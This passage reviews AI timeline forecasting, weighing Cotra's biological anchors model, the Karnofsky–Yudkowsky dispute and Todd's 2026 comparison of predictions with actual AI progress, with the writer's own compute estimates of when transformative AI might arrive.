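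In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes supposes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that researchers work out how it operates. Training might then take 10²⁴ FLOP or less. Developers have already trained models with far more compute, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million at the May 2026 rental price (own calculation). Hardware would have crossed the threshold years ago, so the date would depend on when someone discovered the algorithm.

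Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's report never assumed today's methods would come first. If one expensive route becomes affordable by a certain year, someone will probably have succeeded by then through that route or a cheaper one. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* makes the same case for treating the date as a rough upper limit. Cotra had written that her model probably put the chance too high for the first few years, when data or testing might cause delays, and too low for the distant future, when a different method might exist.

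Yudkowsky replied that an upper limit is valid only if the expensive route works at all, and he suspected that larger versions of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level people expected of GPT-4. Models have since improved far beyond that level, and as Astral Codex Ten points out, no new paradigm has so far replaced the one Cotra assumed. This is imperfect evidence against him, because recent models also rely on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which he did not include in the method he was criticising.

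Karnofsky's defence preserves the logic of the forecast but makes the forecast much less useful. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, then 2052 will have been a correct upper limit, but a government that planned for that date would have been unprepared. Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before 2050 even if current methods were too slow, because researchers would look for something better. That conclusion looks sound, although current methods have improved faster than he expected.

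### Rates, thresholds and the record so far

Since 2025, AI has progressed faster than most forecasts predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitics, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

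| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% reliability (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

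The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd attributes his errors mainly to two misjudgments about the rate of progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. On a steady logarithmic trend, a score that rises from 2% to 4% will later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%.

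The forecasts that held up were about the wider economy. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Scores and revenue show how fast AI is improving, but we can't tell from them how good it has to be to transform the economy.

The main errors in Bio Anchors' rates of hardware and algorithmic progress are known. Cotra also used single values for these rates instead of ranges, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised this for making the model overconfident. The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed that her rate for algorithms rested largely on one paper about image classifiers, but considered this less important than doubts about Moore's law.

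There is little evidence about the threshold so far. The largest estimated training run, for GPT-6 Astra, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms have improved 3× a year since 2020, matching it with 2020 methods would take about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 700 times the centre of the lifetime anchor, 10²⁷ FLOP, so that anchor was too low for neural networks. The central requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is still five orders of magnitude higher. If algorithms have instead improved 6× a year, matching the run with 2020 methods would take 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is less than three and a half orders of magnitude below the central requirement (own calculations).

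If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives at the end of 2027 and counts as transformative, the threshold will have been about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and Cotra's central estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP will have been 10,000 times too high. Correcting the rates first moves her date from 2052 to about 2032, and then correcting the threshold makes it four years earlier. Correcting the threshold first moves the date to 2041, and then correcting the rates moves it to 2027 (own calculations). The rates are the larger error in either order. If no such system appears by the end of 2027, the threshold could still be 10³⁵ FLOP, which growth of 10.7× a year from GPT-6 Astra's level would reach around the end of 2031.
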